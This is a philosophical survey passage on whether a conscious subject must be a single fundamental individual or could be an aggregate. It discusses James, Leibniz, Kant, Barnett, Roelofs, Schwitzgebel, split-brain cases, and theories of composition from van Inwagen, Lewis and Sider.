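# One thing or many: ontological unity and aggregation in theories of consciousness

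## One thing or many: what the distinction means

Ontological unity is the property of being one individual in reality, not just being described as one for convenience. A pile of sand does not seem to have it, because the pile is many grains that we call a "pile" for convenience. A person's experience at a given moment does seem to have it. Someone who sees a red book while hearing a bird sing has one experience that includes both. What in the physical world could be one in the same way? Brains, bodies and computers have enormous numbers of parts, so each seems more like the pile than the experience.

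Some theorists of consciousness hold that a subject (whatever it is that has an experience) must be a single fundamental individual. An individual is fundamental if it does not exist, or have its state, in virtue of anything else. An aggregate is many individuals that may interact closely but are one thing only by description. On this view, no aggregate could be a subject, however well organised it is. These theorists often add that the entangled quantum states that several particles can share provide the kind of individual they need, and that the bits of an ordinary computer do not.

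Descartes wrote in 1641 that he could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and since everything material has parts, he concluded that the mind is not material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) traces the idea through Leibniz to Kant, who rejected Descartes's argument. Interest in the unity of consciousness almost vanished early in the twentieth century and returned from the 1960s on. Like Descartes, theorists who look to entanglement require something undivided, but they search for it within physics.

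### The unity of an experience

The encyclopedia lists at least ten different things called "unity of consciousness." The most relevant here is phenomenal unity, in which several experiences are had together as one experience. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, define it by what an experience is like for the person who has it. There is something it is like to see a book, and something it is like to feel a pain in the shoulder. When one person has both experiences at once, there is also something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain. This joint state includes the other two and is itself an experience.

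Bayne and Chalmers find it plausible but not certain that all of a subject's experiences at a time have this unity. The claim is substantive, since some philosophers have doubted it. Susan Hurley considered a "partial unity" in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other, so that there would be nothing it is like to have all three together.

Phenomenal binding is whatever makes separate contents belong to one experience. It is easy to confuse with the more ordinary task of combining information. The brain may register colour and shape in different areas of the visual cortex, and must match them correctly for a person to report a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. A sorting machine with a camera has to solve a version of this engineering problem too. Bayne and Chalmers call the result access unity, meaning that the contents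 are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. A complete explanation of access unity could still leave open why anyone experiences the combined information. Philosophers make the point with a zombie, an imagined duplicate of a person that functions in exactly the same way, and so combines information equally well, but experiences nothing.

Access unity and phenomenal unity can also separate in a living person, if Bayne and Chalmers read a well-known experiment correctly. In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, then sounded a tone to tell them which row to report. They named 3.3 of the four letters on average, whichever row it was. When asked for the whole array, they named only 4.5 of the twelve. Each row seems to have been available, but not all three jointly, so access unity failed. Yet there was presumably still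 something it was like to see the whole array, sharp or hazy. Bayne and Chalmers admit another reading, on which reporting some letters destroys access to the rest. Their own reading only has to be possible, though, since they conclude only that access unity can break down while phenomenal unity remains.

Phenomenal unity, defined this way, does not settle whether a unified experience has smaller experiences as parts. Bayne later argued that it has such parts, but other philosophers disagree, and Descartes needed a mind without parts. Phenomenal unity also does not require a single area or mechanism in the brain. It is a fact about what an experience is like, and a separate theory is needed to explain what kind of object has the experience.

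### Four ways of being a whole

Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, offers more choices than "one" and "many".

A *simple* has no parts other than itself. The obvious example would be a point particle, but a simple need not be small. Schaffer (2010), in *Monism*, mentions the view that the entire cosmos is an extended simple, a thing that has size and varies from place to place but has no parts.

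In a *fused whole*, the former parts no longer exist as separate things. Good physical examples are scarce, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* comes close. It notes that hydrogen atoms survive as parts of the water when hydrogen burns, but not when a thermonuclear reaction turns hydrogen into helium. Helium is still an imperfect example, because its nucleus has protons and neutrons as parts.

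A *prior whole* has parts that depend on it, but it does not depend on them. Schaffer introduces the idea with a circle and its two semicircles. One can think of the circle as built from the semicircles, or of the semicircles as abstractions from a circle that comes first. On the second picture, the circle is a prior whole.

In an *ordinary composite*, the whole depends on the parts. A pile of sand has its weight and shape because its grains have their weights and positions.

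To decide which of these are fundamental, Schaffer uses a short definition. Let C*x* mean that *x* is a concrete object and D*xy* that *x* depends on *y*. Then *x* is basic (B*x*) when

B*x* = C*x* and there is no *y* such that C*y* and D*xy*.

An ordinary composite always fails this test because it depends on its parts. A simple, a fused whole or a prior whole can pass, but not always. If a semicircle is prior to its own two halves, it is a prior whole, but it still depends on the circle. A particle without parts might likewise depend on some larger system. A fused whole came from earlier things, but it does not depend on them now because they no longer exist. A single fundamental individual is therefore a simple, a fused whole or a prior whole that depends on no other concrete thing, larger or smaller.

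Schaffer acknowledges that this rests on three assumptions: objects stand in relations of dependence, the chains of dependence end somewhere, and a whole is not identical with its parts taken together. A philosopher who rejects the third assumption thinks that the one literally is the many, so the question of which comes first does not arise.

### More than the sum of its parts

People who think something is a real individual often call it more than the sum of its parts. The phrase has several senses, most of which have nothing to do with what is fundamental.

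The claim that a whole is more than the sum of its parts sometimes means only that arrangement matters. Smith and Mulligan, in *Pieces of a Theory*, quote Aristotle's comparison of a heap with a syllable: "ba" is not the same as "b" and "a". The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel discussed such cases in *Wholes, sums, and organic unities* (1952) and in a section with the same title in his book *The Structure of Science*. He argued that it is trivially true that a melody is not the sum of its notes if "sum" means the notes in no particular order. As a mathematical parallel, he gave the series 1, 3, 5, … 2, 4, 6, …, which places all the odd whole numbers before the even ones. This series is more than the sum of the odd and even numbers only if "sum" means an unordered collection. If the sum is instead the ordered odd numbers followed by the ordered even numbers, it is exactly the series.

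The phrase is a stronger claim when it concerns behaviour. It then means that nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by adding up what the parts would do separately. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, published the best-known physical example in 1920. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002) quotes his book's definition of a Gestalt as a mental phenomenon whose typical properties do not derive from similar properties of its parts. Köhler wanted to show that physics contains Gestalten too.

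Köhler's example was electric charge on an insulated piece of metal. The charge spreads over the surface until the electric potential is the same everywhere, and it is densest where the surface curves most. On an ellipsoid, the density is proportional to the fourth root of the curvature. If the ellipsoid is shaped like a rugby ball twice as long as it is wide, the tips have sixteen times the curvature of the waist and therefore twice the charge density. This pattern depends on the conductor's shape, not on the type of metal or the amount of charge. Nobody can build it up region by region, because charge placed in one region spreads at once and changes the density everywhere else. Köhler contrasted such systems with machines, which, according to the encyclopedia article *Köhler, Wolfgang (1887–1967)*, he regarded as no more than the sums of their parts.

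*Wolfgang Köhler on facts and values* (Martinelli, 2015) explains that Köhler denied that neural processes are aggregates of isolated units, and that he expected the structure of a perception to match the structure of the underlying electrical process in the brain. In 1949, Köhler and Richard Held recorded currents from the scalps of people watching a moving object, and the currents changed direction along with the object. But Köhler never managed to show that such currents play the role in perception that his theory gave them.

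Nagel accepted the facts about the conductor and denied that they prevent an analysis into parts. Whether anyone can assemble a system piece by piece is one question. Whether its behaviour follows from a theory of its constituents, together with their arrangement, is another, and for the conductor it does follow. Each charged particle contributes to the potential at any point an amount that depends only on its charge and its distance, and the contributions add. With so many particles that their charge counts as a smooth layer, the total

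V(r) = k Σ *qᵢ* / |r − *rᵢ*|

has to come out the same at every point r of the surface, where *qᵢ* is the charge of particle *i*, *rᵢ* its position and k a constant. Until it does, the charges keep moving. For a given shape and total charge only one distribution meets the condition. The mutual dependence that impressed Köhler is real, and it is a consequence of what the particles do to one another.

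Nagel also doubted that there is a sharp line between interdependent wholes and mere sums. Köhler's example of a mere sum was three stones, one each in Africa, Australia and the United States, on the grounds that moving one has no effect on the others. According to physics, it does affect them, by an amount too small to measure. Interdependence therefore comes in degrees, but the strict view of subjects requires a yes-or-no answer. Nagel proposed that such systems count as sums if the laws of the whole follow from a theory of the parts. On that definition, whether something is a sum depends on the theory. The thermal properties of solids are sums relative to quantum theory, but were not relative to nineteenth-century kinetic theory. Yet whether a solid is an individual can hardly depend on which theory physicists hold.

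A stronger sense requires that the states of the parts not fix the state of the whole, so that two wholes could differ even if their parts were in the same states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism restricts what counts as a fact about the parts. This restriction is necessary because the parts would trivially fix the whole if those facts included the relation of composing exactly this whole with all its properties. Even with such relations excluded, Köhler's conductor does not qualify, because anyone who knows where every charge is knows the entire pattern. Most classical wholes are like this, although classical electromagnetism, formulated as a gauge theory, contains some quantities that do not divide among places. Entangled quantum systems are the standard example of wholes that the parts do not fix.

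Finally, the phrase can mean that the whole exists in addition to its parts, or that it is more basic than they are. These meanings differ, because a complete inventory might have to list a table as well as its atoms even though the table depends on them for its existence. Only a whole that is more basic than its parts could be a single fundamental individual.

Neither the syllable nor the conductor supports this last claim. Köhler's charges have their own positions and strengths, and the pattern exists because of them. If he had been right about currents in the brain, the brain would have had only the conductor's kind of unity. But Nagel's analysis does not refute the claim. He asked whether the laws of a whole follow from a theory of its parts, and a philosopher can say yes and still hold that the whole comes first, just as one can work out the geometry of a circle from its semicircles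 without deciding which depends on which. A state that the parts do not determine seems to be better evidence for the claim, though someone who treats a quantum state only as giving the probabilities of measurement results has little reason to infer a new object from it.

### The argument from unity

The strict view rests on an argument of three steps:

1. A subject is one individual.
2. An aggregate is not one individual.
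3. So no aggregate is a subject.

The argument is valid if "individual" means the same thing in both premises, and it is easy to let the meaning slip.

Suppose an individual is anything that is really one thing, whether or not it depends on something else. Phenomenal unity then gives the first premise fair support, since one experience suggests one thing that has it. The second premise is true by the definition of an aggregate. But the conclusion is weak, because it excludes only things that are merely described as one. A brain might be a real thing that depends on its cells, and then the argument would not exclude it.

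If "individual" instead means a single fundamental individual, then no ordinary composite is one, and neither are brains if they are ordinary composites. Defenders of the strict view want this result, but it requires a much stronger first premise, that a subject depends on nothing else. Seeing a book and feeling a pain in one experience does not establish that. A defender who uses the unity of experience to support the first premise, and then uses the second to exclude everything with more basic parts, has changed the meaning of "individual" between the two premises.

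The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that only a fundamental thing could have a unified experience. Defenders often look for that reason in William James's example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence.

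## Twelve people with one word each: why a group of minds is said not to be a mind

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men line up or crowd together, and however hard each thinks about his own word, James concludes that "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence." Hardly anyone disagrees, but it is difficult to say what follows from this.

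James was attacking what he called the mind-stuff theory. Some evolutionary thinkers of his time reasoned that consciousness could not have appeared from nothing, so every atom must have a speck of it, and the specks must have fused into minds as the atoms massed into brains. Panpsychists, who hold that even the smallest physical things have some form of experience, still face his objection. Philosophers now call it the combination problem, the problem of explaining how small subjects or experiences could together make up one larger subject. Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, credits William Seager with the name, which dates from 1995.

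Pack a hundred feelings as closely as you like, James argued, and each remains the feeling it was, ignorant of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group also appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact. He made the same point with two ideas. Someone who thinks of *a* and *b* together knows both, but if one person thinks of *a* and another thinks of *b*, nobody knows both. To treat these situations as the same is like confusing the sum of two squares with the square of a sum. The correct equation is

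(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

The term 2*ab* is in neither square, so the comparison supports James. But anyone who knows *a* and *b* can calculate 2*ab*. Similarly, a thought of the whole sentence is not the same as twelve thoughts of single words, but it might follow from those thoughts together with some relation among them. James denied this too, holding that nobody could ever deduce the new feeling from the old ones. The example of the twelve men does not show that he was right, because the men are not related in any way that anyone would expect to produce a thought of the whole sentence.

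In a footnote, James says that a higher mental state does arise when lower ones come together, and insists only that it is something new and not the sum of the lower ones. His example therefore excludes the idea that twelve thoughts, just by existing, already are one thought, but it leaves room for a group mind produced by some law of nature.

### What the thoughts would have to act on

The example rests on James's general claim that every combination we know of is an effect that the units have on something other than themselves. Muscle fibres pull together because they share a tendon. If they are cut loose from it, each may contract as strongly as before, but they no longer pull together. Two forces have a resultant only if there is a body for them to push. Even water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, and its new properties are their joint effects on our senses and on other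 substances.

By this principle, the twelve thoughts would need a thirteenth thing to act on, and it would already have to be a single thing. James had trouble finding one in the brain. He rejected the brain as a whole because he thought "entire brain" was only our name for how a great many molecules appear to an observer. He also rejected a single master cell that receives the influence of all the others, because anatomists had found no such cell and a cell is itself made of many molecules. A soul fitted the principle best, and James called it the line of least logical resistance. But he left it out of his psychology and settled for a correlation between each whole state of consciousness and the whole activity of the brain.

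The principle depends on James's view of ordinary objects. He thought that atoms of matter do not compose physical things at all, and that "thing" is our name for atoms in a certain grouping. If so, no brain or group is a subject, because there are no brains or groups. Someone who thinks that atoms do make up tables and bodies has no reason to accept the principle in general, and would need a special reason to apply it to feelings. Units can also affect one another without any third thing, as the charges on Köhler's conductor do. James later accepted, in the lectures published as *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), that states of consciousness can compound, and believed that he had to give up his earlier logic to do so.

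### Being one and being at all

Leibniz anticipated James in *Correspondence with Arnauld*, his letters of 1686 and 1687 to the theologian Antoine Arnauld about what makes something a real individual. He takes two famous diamonds, the Grand Duke's and the Great Mogul's. We can call them a pair, but the pair exists only in thought. Bringing them together would make the pair look more like one thing, but neither contact nor common movement produces a single substance. He says the same of a flock of sheep, even if someone ties them together so that they can walk only in step. If a machine were a substance, he adds, a circle of men holding hands would be one too.

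Leibniz thought that something must be truly one to be truly a being. He treated this as an axiom: what is not truly *one* being is not truly one *being*. He argued for it with a regress. An aggregate gets all its reality from its members. If those members are also aggregates, they must get theirs from their own members, and if this never stops, none of them has any reality. So either nothing in the physical world is real, or it contains true unities.

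In *The Correspondence between Leibniz and Arnauld* (2009), a modernised edition of their letters, Arnauld calls Leibniz's argument a quibble over words, since Leibniz had simply defined a substance as something with true unity. Arnauld suggests that a block of marble might be many substances joined together, which would still be something, and that perhaps matter by its nature has no true unity. He also accepts that unity comes in degrees. He thinks a watch, whose parts work towards one end, has more unity than a heap of stones, and plants and animals have more still, though none of them has the unity of a mind.

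Even if the regress works, it doesn't establish the strict view of subjects, because it implies that there are true unities but not that every subject is one. Leibniz granted that aggregates have as much reality as the true unity in their ingredients gives them, and a brain could be real in that way. The examples of the diamonds and the sheep do show that no amount of connection will satisfy someone who wants true unity. Leibniz himself said that connection comes in degrees, and he thought a higher degree only gives us a better excuse for counting many things as one.

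### Kant's verse

Kant used a very similar example a century before James. It appears in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in the second of his "paralogisms", or faulty inferences about the soul, which concerns the soul's simplicity. The argument is that if a composite thing thinks, each part of it must contain part of the thought. But several beings who each have one word of a verse do not together have the thought of the whole verse. So whatever thinks the whole verse cannot be composite.

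Kant called this the Achilles of such arguments, meaning the strongest of them, and he stated it in order to reject it. He disputed the premise that only an absolutely single thinker can produce a thought with many elements, though not the point about the divided words, and asked how anyone could know that premise. It does not follow from the meanings of its terms, because a thought made up of many ideas has a collective unity, and as far as mere concepts go, several substances acting together might produce it, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of all its parts. Experience cannot establish the premise either, because it cannot reveal that something *must* be so.

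Kant thought the premise seems obvious because of the word "I". Anyone who thinks the verse has to think of all its words as "mine", and the "I" in that thought has no parts. But it has no parts because it has hardly any content. It picks out the thinker without describing it. The simplicity of the idea "I" is therefore no evidence that the thinker is simple, just as the lack of streets in a dot on a map is no evidence that the city it stands for has none.

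Some philosophers find Kant's comparison with motion unconvincing. Vallicella, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness*, observes that Tom, Dick and Harry can divide up the work of loading a truck, but not that of hearing a melody or understanding a sentence. He adds that to hear the difference between a C major chord and a C minor chord played after it, a listener needs a consciousness that takes in both. He concludes that no material system can be conscious, including any artificial intelligence. But the parts of a listener's brain differ from Tom and Dick, who each hear a note and do nothing with it, so that neither hears the tune. Kant said that thinking about the concept cannot settle whether such parts could jointly hear a tune, and Vallicella leaves open whether consciousness might emerge from matter.

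### The pair that feels nothing

In the more recent *You are Simple*, Barnett tries to supply the missing premise. He starts from two people who pinch their arms at the same moment and feel exactly similar pains. The pair itself feels nothing. Barnett thinks that no pair of people could be conscious, and he argues by eliminating the alternatives that the best explanation is that a conscious being must be simple.

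A larger group seems no more likely to be conscious than a pair. It seems just as absurd that everyone on Earth could be in agony while the collection of them is in bliss. Arranging the people like parts of a brain doesn't seem to help either. Barnett imagines scientists who shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres, train them to do what the hemispheres do, and put them in his skull. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, one of the tiny people identifies the signal and notifies the other, and together they make him turn his head and say "Stop that!" Barnett allows that McCartney may still be conscious, but the idea that the *pair* is conscious is no easier to accept.

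The kind of part also seems not to matter, since a conscious pair of carrots, electrons or neurons is no more believable than a conscious pair of people. Moving from a collection to a structure does not help either. Unlike a collection of atoms, a structure such as a clay bowl does not survive having its atoms scattered. The brain-like system in McCartney's skull is a structure, and Barnett finds it no better a candidate for consciousness than the pair of people.

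A materialist will answer that consciousness requires very many parts, of the right kind and in the right arrangement, all at once, so testing these requirements one at a time cannot show that they are irrelevant. Barnett anticipates this and changes them together. He borrows a case from Ned Block in which billions of little men in a head do the work of its neurons. Then he imagines real neurons miles apart, connected by radio. Finally, he leaves the body intact and gives an observer magic goggles, the strongest of which show the body as a cloud of particles, like stars on a clear night. Barnett says that it seems no more possible for this cloud to taste French fries than for a galaxy to taste them.

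The argument depends on the goggles case, because it is the only one in which the candidate for consciousness is an ordinary living person. A materialist already believes that this body is conscious and can say that the goggles hide the relevant facts. They show where the particles are, but not how billions of them affect one another over time. The goggles would also make it hard to believe that the body is digesting its lunch, and digestion certainly takes place in something with parts. So the number, arrangement and kind of parts, taken together, could still explain the difference between a person and a pair of people, even though Barnett has made that explanation feel wrong.

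A pair of people may also fail to be conscious because no such object exists over and above the two people. Or consciousness may be "maximal", so that no conscious thing is part of a larger conscious thing. Merricks, in *Maximality and Consciousness*, quotes Theodore Sider's comparison with rocks. A large hunk of a rock is not itself a rock while it is attached to the rest, and Sider thinks that whether something is conscious also depends on what it is attached to. Merricks rejects that dependence. If Sider is right, a pair of people is not conscious because its members already are, so the argument does not count against consciousness in a brain that has no conscious parts. Maximality cannot explain why a pair of carrots is not conscious, but nothing the carrots do together suggests that it is.

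*The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (Barnett 2008), an earlier paper, is more cautious. It claims only that our naive conception of a conscious being demands simplicity, which leaves open whether the conception is correct. Barnett also mentions that the conception might demand something *fundamental*, which would rule out a pair because a pair owes its existence to its two members. He sees no conflict between the two proposals because he assumes that nothing composite is fundamental. But a whole that is prior to its parts does not depend on them. If our intuition is about dependence, it permits a subject with parts, as long as the whole is prior to them. Barnett's examples don't show which demand we are making, because the parts of every composite in them could exist without it. Theorists who want a subject to be an entangled whole need the demand to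 be for something fundamental, but Barnett argues for simplicity.

### Could experiences bond?

Roelofs separates three claims that discussions of these examples often conflate. *Experiential Simplicity* is Barnett's claim that a subject cannot have parts. *Anti-Nesting* is the weaker claim that a subject cannot have parts that are themselves subjects. *Anti-Combination* is the still weaker claim that the experiences of a subject's parts, and the relations among them, cannot explain the experience of the whole. James argued for Anti-Combination. A person could accept it and still believe that a brain, made entirely of unconscious cells, is a subject.

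Philip Goff has argued on both sides of Anti-Combination. He first defended it against panpsychists, with a variation on the philosopher's zombie. In this version, every particle in a human body has its own tiny experience and the body behaves normally, but the person as a whole has no experience. The description seems coherent. If it is, the small subjects do not by themselves add up to a large one.

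Goff later proposed a solution, which he called phenomenal bonding. The twelve men, and the particles in his own example, are related by distance and cause. Perhaps subjects can also be related in another way that necessarily makes them form a further subject. The zombie description would then be coherent only because it leaves this relation out. Goff admits that we have no clear idea of what bonding is, but he argues that we should expect this even if bonding happens all the time. Physics describes what things do, not how one experience relates to another, and introspection acquaints each of us with only one subject, never with a relation between two.

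An unknown bonding relation might make combination possible, which answers the claim that it is impossible but does not explain how it works. The proposal also leaves open which things bond. Goff has suggested that bonding might be the inner nature of the spatial relation, but everything in space is spatially related to everything else. Any collection would then form a subject, including the twelve men, and James's example would be wrong. A rarer relation would avoid this problem, but nobody has identified one.

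### Could a part and a whole share an experience?

Roelofs tries to do without a mysterious relation. We usually assume that an experience has exactly one owner, because your pain cannot be mine. Roelofs proposes that this holds only between separate subjects, and that a whole is not separate from its parts. A part and the whole that contains it could then both really have the same experience. Barnett considers a similar idea when he notes that a house is on fire if its roof is, but he thinks the house has that property only in a secondary sense. He doubts that a whole can have its parts' experiences even in that sense.

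Sharing alone would give the group twelve separate thoughts of words, which is all that James allowed, but no thought of the sentence. Roelofs therefore adds an account of unity based on how we perceive the hidden parts of objects. Someone who looks at a mug from the front has some sense that it has a back. Roelofs suggests that each experience in a unified mind similarly has a character that points to the others it occurs with. The twelve men's thoughts lack this character because each man thinks only of his own word.

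James would have objected that a feeling is exactly what it feels like, so a man's thought of his word cannot come to point to the other eleven without becoming a different thought, one that already gives him an inkling of the sentence. Roelofs's account requires the thought to change in this way. The parts of a unified mind would therefore not be self-contained thinkers who happen to belong to something bigger, which seems reasonable for a panpsychist to accept. Roelofs also argues elsewhere that experiences belonging to different subjects can probably be unified only if the subjects overlap, either by having a part in common or by one being part of the other.

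Human beings hardly ever overlap in this way. James quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who said that a blind man and a deaf man could not compare colours with sounds between them, even if they had grown together like Siamese twins. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, come near to testing this. Their skulls are joined and a bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family and doctors report that each can respond to things that only the other sees. They might be sharing one experience, or they might equally be having two similar experiences with a common cause, and it is hard to think of an observation that would tell us which. Brentano may still be right that joined people could not compare a colour with a sound between them, but physical connection does make a difference.

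### A conscious country

Hilary Putnam introduced the functionalist theory that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He also wanted to deny that a swarm of bees could feel pain, so he stipulated that nothing with conscious parts can be conscious. Barnett points out that if the nature of the parts is irrelevant and no system of people is conscious, then replacing the people with neurons cannot make the system conscious, so no system of any kind is conscious. Barnett welcomes this conclusion. A materialist has to reject it, either by holding that the nature of the parts matters or by accepting that a system of people might be conscious.

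Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialists should take the idea of a conscious group seriously, and used the United States as his example. He begins with imaginary aliens. One species has a brain distributed among many detachable limbs, which exchange signals by light. Another has a head full of insects that do the work of neurons. If these aliens talked and behaved as intelligently as we do, a materialist would have no good reason to deny that they were conscious, so a conscious being does not have to be compact or have neurons. Schwitzgebel then treats the United States as a single, spread-out object with people among its parts. Its members exchange enormous amounts of information, and it reacts to threats, pursues goals, monitors its own condition and issues statements about itself. He asks what a rabbit has that the United States lacks, if materialism is true and we set aside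 our prejudice about what a conscious being looks like.

Putnam's condition would exclude the country, but Schwitzgebel thinks the condition is arbitrary. Suppose that tiny conscious aliens gradually took over the work of some of the particles in your brain and changed nothing else. It would be odd if you lost consciousness just because they had moved in. Barnett notes a weakness in the appeal to common sense as well. If our resistance to group minds comes from a general feeling that no composite can be conscious, materialists cannot rely on that feeling to rule out group minds, because they already reject it in the case of brains.

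Schwitzgebel's claim is conditional, and he presents the conclusion as something bizarre that materialists must either accept or find a principled way to avoid. They might reply that citizens exchange information much more slowly than neurons do, or that consciousness requires a particular kind of processing that no country has. Neither reply would show that a group *cannot* be a subject. A conscious United States would also be consistent with James's example of the twelve men. James's men do not tell each other their words, whereas any experience the United States had would depend on how its citizens interact and would not be a collection of their private thoughts.

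### Must there be a definite number of subjects?

All of these arguments assume that subjects come in whole numbers, which Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson question. On most naturalistic theories, consciousness depends on complicated processes that can be connected to different degrees. If two brains were joined one nerve fibre at a time, there would be two subjects at the start and, with enough fibres, perhaps one. It would be surprising if a single fibre made the difference. Schwitzgebel and Nelson conclude that in between there might be no definite number of subjects, and that we may count minds in whole numbers only because most animals have well-separated brains.

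Split-brain patients may be an actual case. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In everyday life the patients behave much like anyone else. In experiments, a picture shown to the left of where they are looking goes to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. Patients often say they saw nothing, while their left hand picks out the matching object. In 1971 Thomas Nagel considered whether such a patient has one mind, two minds, or a second mind only during the experiments, and concluded that no whole number of minds was right.

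In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues complicated this picture by describing two patients who could indicate, by speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. The patients seem unified for some purposes and divided for others, which would fit Hurley's partial unity. Calling such a patient one subject ignores the gap between the two separated experiences, and calling the patient two subjects counts the shared experience twice.

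Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny that our inability to imagine being somewhere between one subject and two counts against the possibility. They argue that it makes no sense to demand that we imagine this, because we would have to imagine one definite thing it is like to be such an entity, and on their view there is no one definite thing it is like. They add that we cannot imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either, and that this is no reason to think bats lack it.

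The evidence from the patients does not prove them right. The experiments measure only access unity, and Sperling's letter experiments suggest that this can fail while phenomenal unity remains. A defender of the strict view can therefore say that each patient has exactly one subject or exactly two, and that we cannot find out which. That position is consistent, but the evidence cannot support it, and it requires a sharp line between one subject and two somewhere in a series of brains that differ by one fibre at a time. If there is no such line, a subject is probably not a single fundamental individual, because there should be a definite number of fundamental individuals.

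James's example does not cover these cases, because no fibres connect his twelve men. It shows that thoughts held separately do not add up to one thought, but it leaves open whether parts in some closer relation could share a thought.

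## A table and a living body: when parts make up one object

If parts in some close relation could share a thought, that relation would presumably also make them into one thing. Metaphysicians study the more general question of when parts make up one thing, whether or not minds are involved. In *When Are Objects Parts?*, van Inwagen (1987) asks what someone with unlimited power over some non-overlapping material objects would have to do to make them compose something. He calls this the special composition question.

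He uses "compose" in an exact sense. The *x*s compose *y* when

- every one of the *x*s is a part of *y*,
- no two of the *x*s overlap, and
- every part of *y* overlaps at least one of the *x*s.

The bricks of a brick house compose it, as do its northern and southern halves, and its atoms. An answer to the question of when parts make up one object would not tell us what composition is. Van Inwagen compares the rule that a number has a reciprocal whenever it is not zero, which someone could know without knowing what a reciprocal is. An answer would also leave open whether a whole depends on its parts, which is the more important question for the strict view of subjects.

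Van Inwagen does not believe that things compose an object whenever they touch. Contact does seem to matter in some cases. Ten thousand scattered wooden blocks do not seem to compose anything, but they do seem to compose something once someone stacks them into a model of Salisbury Cathedral. But if contact were enough, two people shaking hands would bring into existence an object shaped like a statue of two people shaking hands, and it would perish when they let go. Van Inwagen does not believe in this object, though he admits that he knows of nothing more plausible from which to prove that he is right. He also asks whether the same object would come back if one of them later touched the other's knee with an elbow. Fastening things together seems no better. If the two people's fingers locked so that they could not let go, they still would not compose a further object. Leibniz likewise thought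 that tying sheep together would not make them one object.

### Always or never

David Lewis held that you don't have to do anything to objects to make them compose a further object. Any objects do, however scattered, so your nose and the Eiffel Tower compose one. On this view, called universalism, the number of objects grows quickly with the number of simples. If there are three simples, there are also three pairs and the trio, which makes seven objects. With *n* simples there are 2ⁿ − 1 objects, assuming that the same simples never compose two different things.

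Lewis argued for universalism from vagueness. Suppose that two simples compose something only when they are close enough together, and move them towards each other in tiny steps. Perhaps a single step brings a new object into existence, but it seems arbitrary that one step should matter so much when the step before it did nothing. The alternative is that at some distances it is indefinite whether the simples compose anything. In that case it is also indefinite whether there are two things or three. But "there are at least three things" is, in logical notation,

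∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (*x* ≠ *y* and *x* ≠ *z* and *y* ≠ *z*),

and nothing in this formula seems to be vague in the way that "close" is. Lewis concluded that composition cannot be a matter of being close enough, or of anything else that comes in degrees.

On universalism, every aggregate is one object. Barnett's pair of people exists just as much as either person does, so we cannot explain why the pair feels no pain by saying that there is no such thing as the pair. Nothing is "one only by description", so a defender of the strict view has to distinguish subjects from aggregates in another way. The natural way is by dependence, since a pile exists because its grains do, while a subject supposedly does not exist because of anything else. That is a real difference, but the unity of experience gives little reason to think that subjects are independent in this way. If even a nose and a tower make up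 one object, the fact that a subject is one object does not suggest that it is fundamental.

Lewis's argument also permits the opposite answer, that things never compose anything. Sider (2013) defends this view, called nihilism, in *Against Parthood*. He imagines three particles in a triangle. He and his opponents agree about the particles' charges, masses and positions, and disagree only about whether there is a fourth thing that has the three as parts. Ordinary evidence seems neutral, because particles arranged like a table would look and feel like a table.

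Sider argues mainly that the nihilist's theory is simpler. Physics makes its predictions from laws about things without parts, so a theory of what is fundamental can drop the notion of a part, and all the laws about parts, without predicting any less. He compares this notion to absolute rest in Newton's physics. Newton's laws work equally well without absolute rest, and most philosophers of physics think it would have been reasonable to leave it out even if Newton had been right about motion. Sider admits that his case is tentative. It fails if matter has no smallest parts, and he allows that the physics of spacetime may need some kind of complex object, a role he proposes to fill with sets.

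According to nihilism, nothing has parts, so a table, a living body and a brain are all just many simples. This makes the contrast between unity and aggregation very sharp, but a living body counts as an aggregate, just as a table does. No whole can be prior to its parts, and if a subject must be one thing, it has to be a simple, as Barnett also concluded.

On a third general view, composition as identity, a house *is* its bricks in the same sense that the morning star is the evening star. This explains why someone who has paid for all the bricks in a wall would be annoyed by a second bill for the wall. But it is hard to see how one thing could be identical with many. Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, denies that a single statue could be identical with its many atoms. If a wall is identical with its bricks and also with its atoms, then the bricks are identical with the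 atoms. Each atom is one of the atoms, so it must also be one of the bricks, which is false. A defender can block this step by revising the logic of "one of", but that makes the view somewhat less plausible. The defender would also have to deal with entangled particles, which have a joint state that does not come from separate states of each particle.

If a whole is identical to its parts taken together, then everything with parts is both one and many. Asking whether a brain is an individual or an aggregate would be like asking whether a couple is one couple or two people. The question of whether the whole or its parts are more fundamental would also no longer arise.

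### Van Inwagen's living things

In *Material Beings* (1990), van Inwagen defends an answer between the two extremes. As Sider (1993) states it in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*, some material objects compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life, or there is only one of them. By "a life" van Inwagen means a biological process that maintains itself while particles enter and leave it. He adds that the same particles cannot constitute two lives at once. On this view, the only material things are simples and organisms, so there are no tables, stars or corpses.

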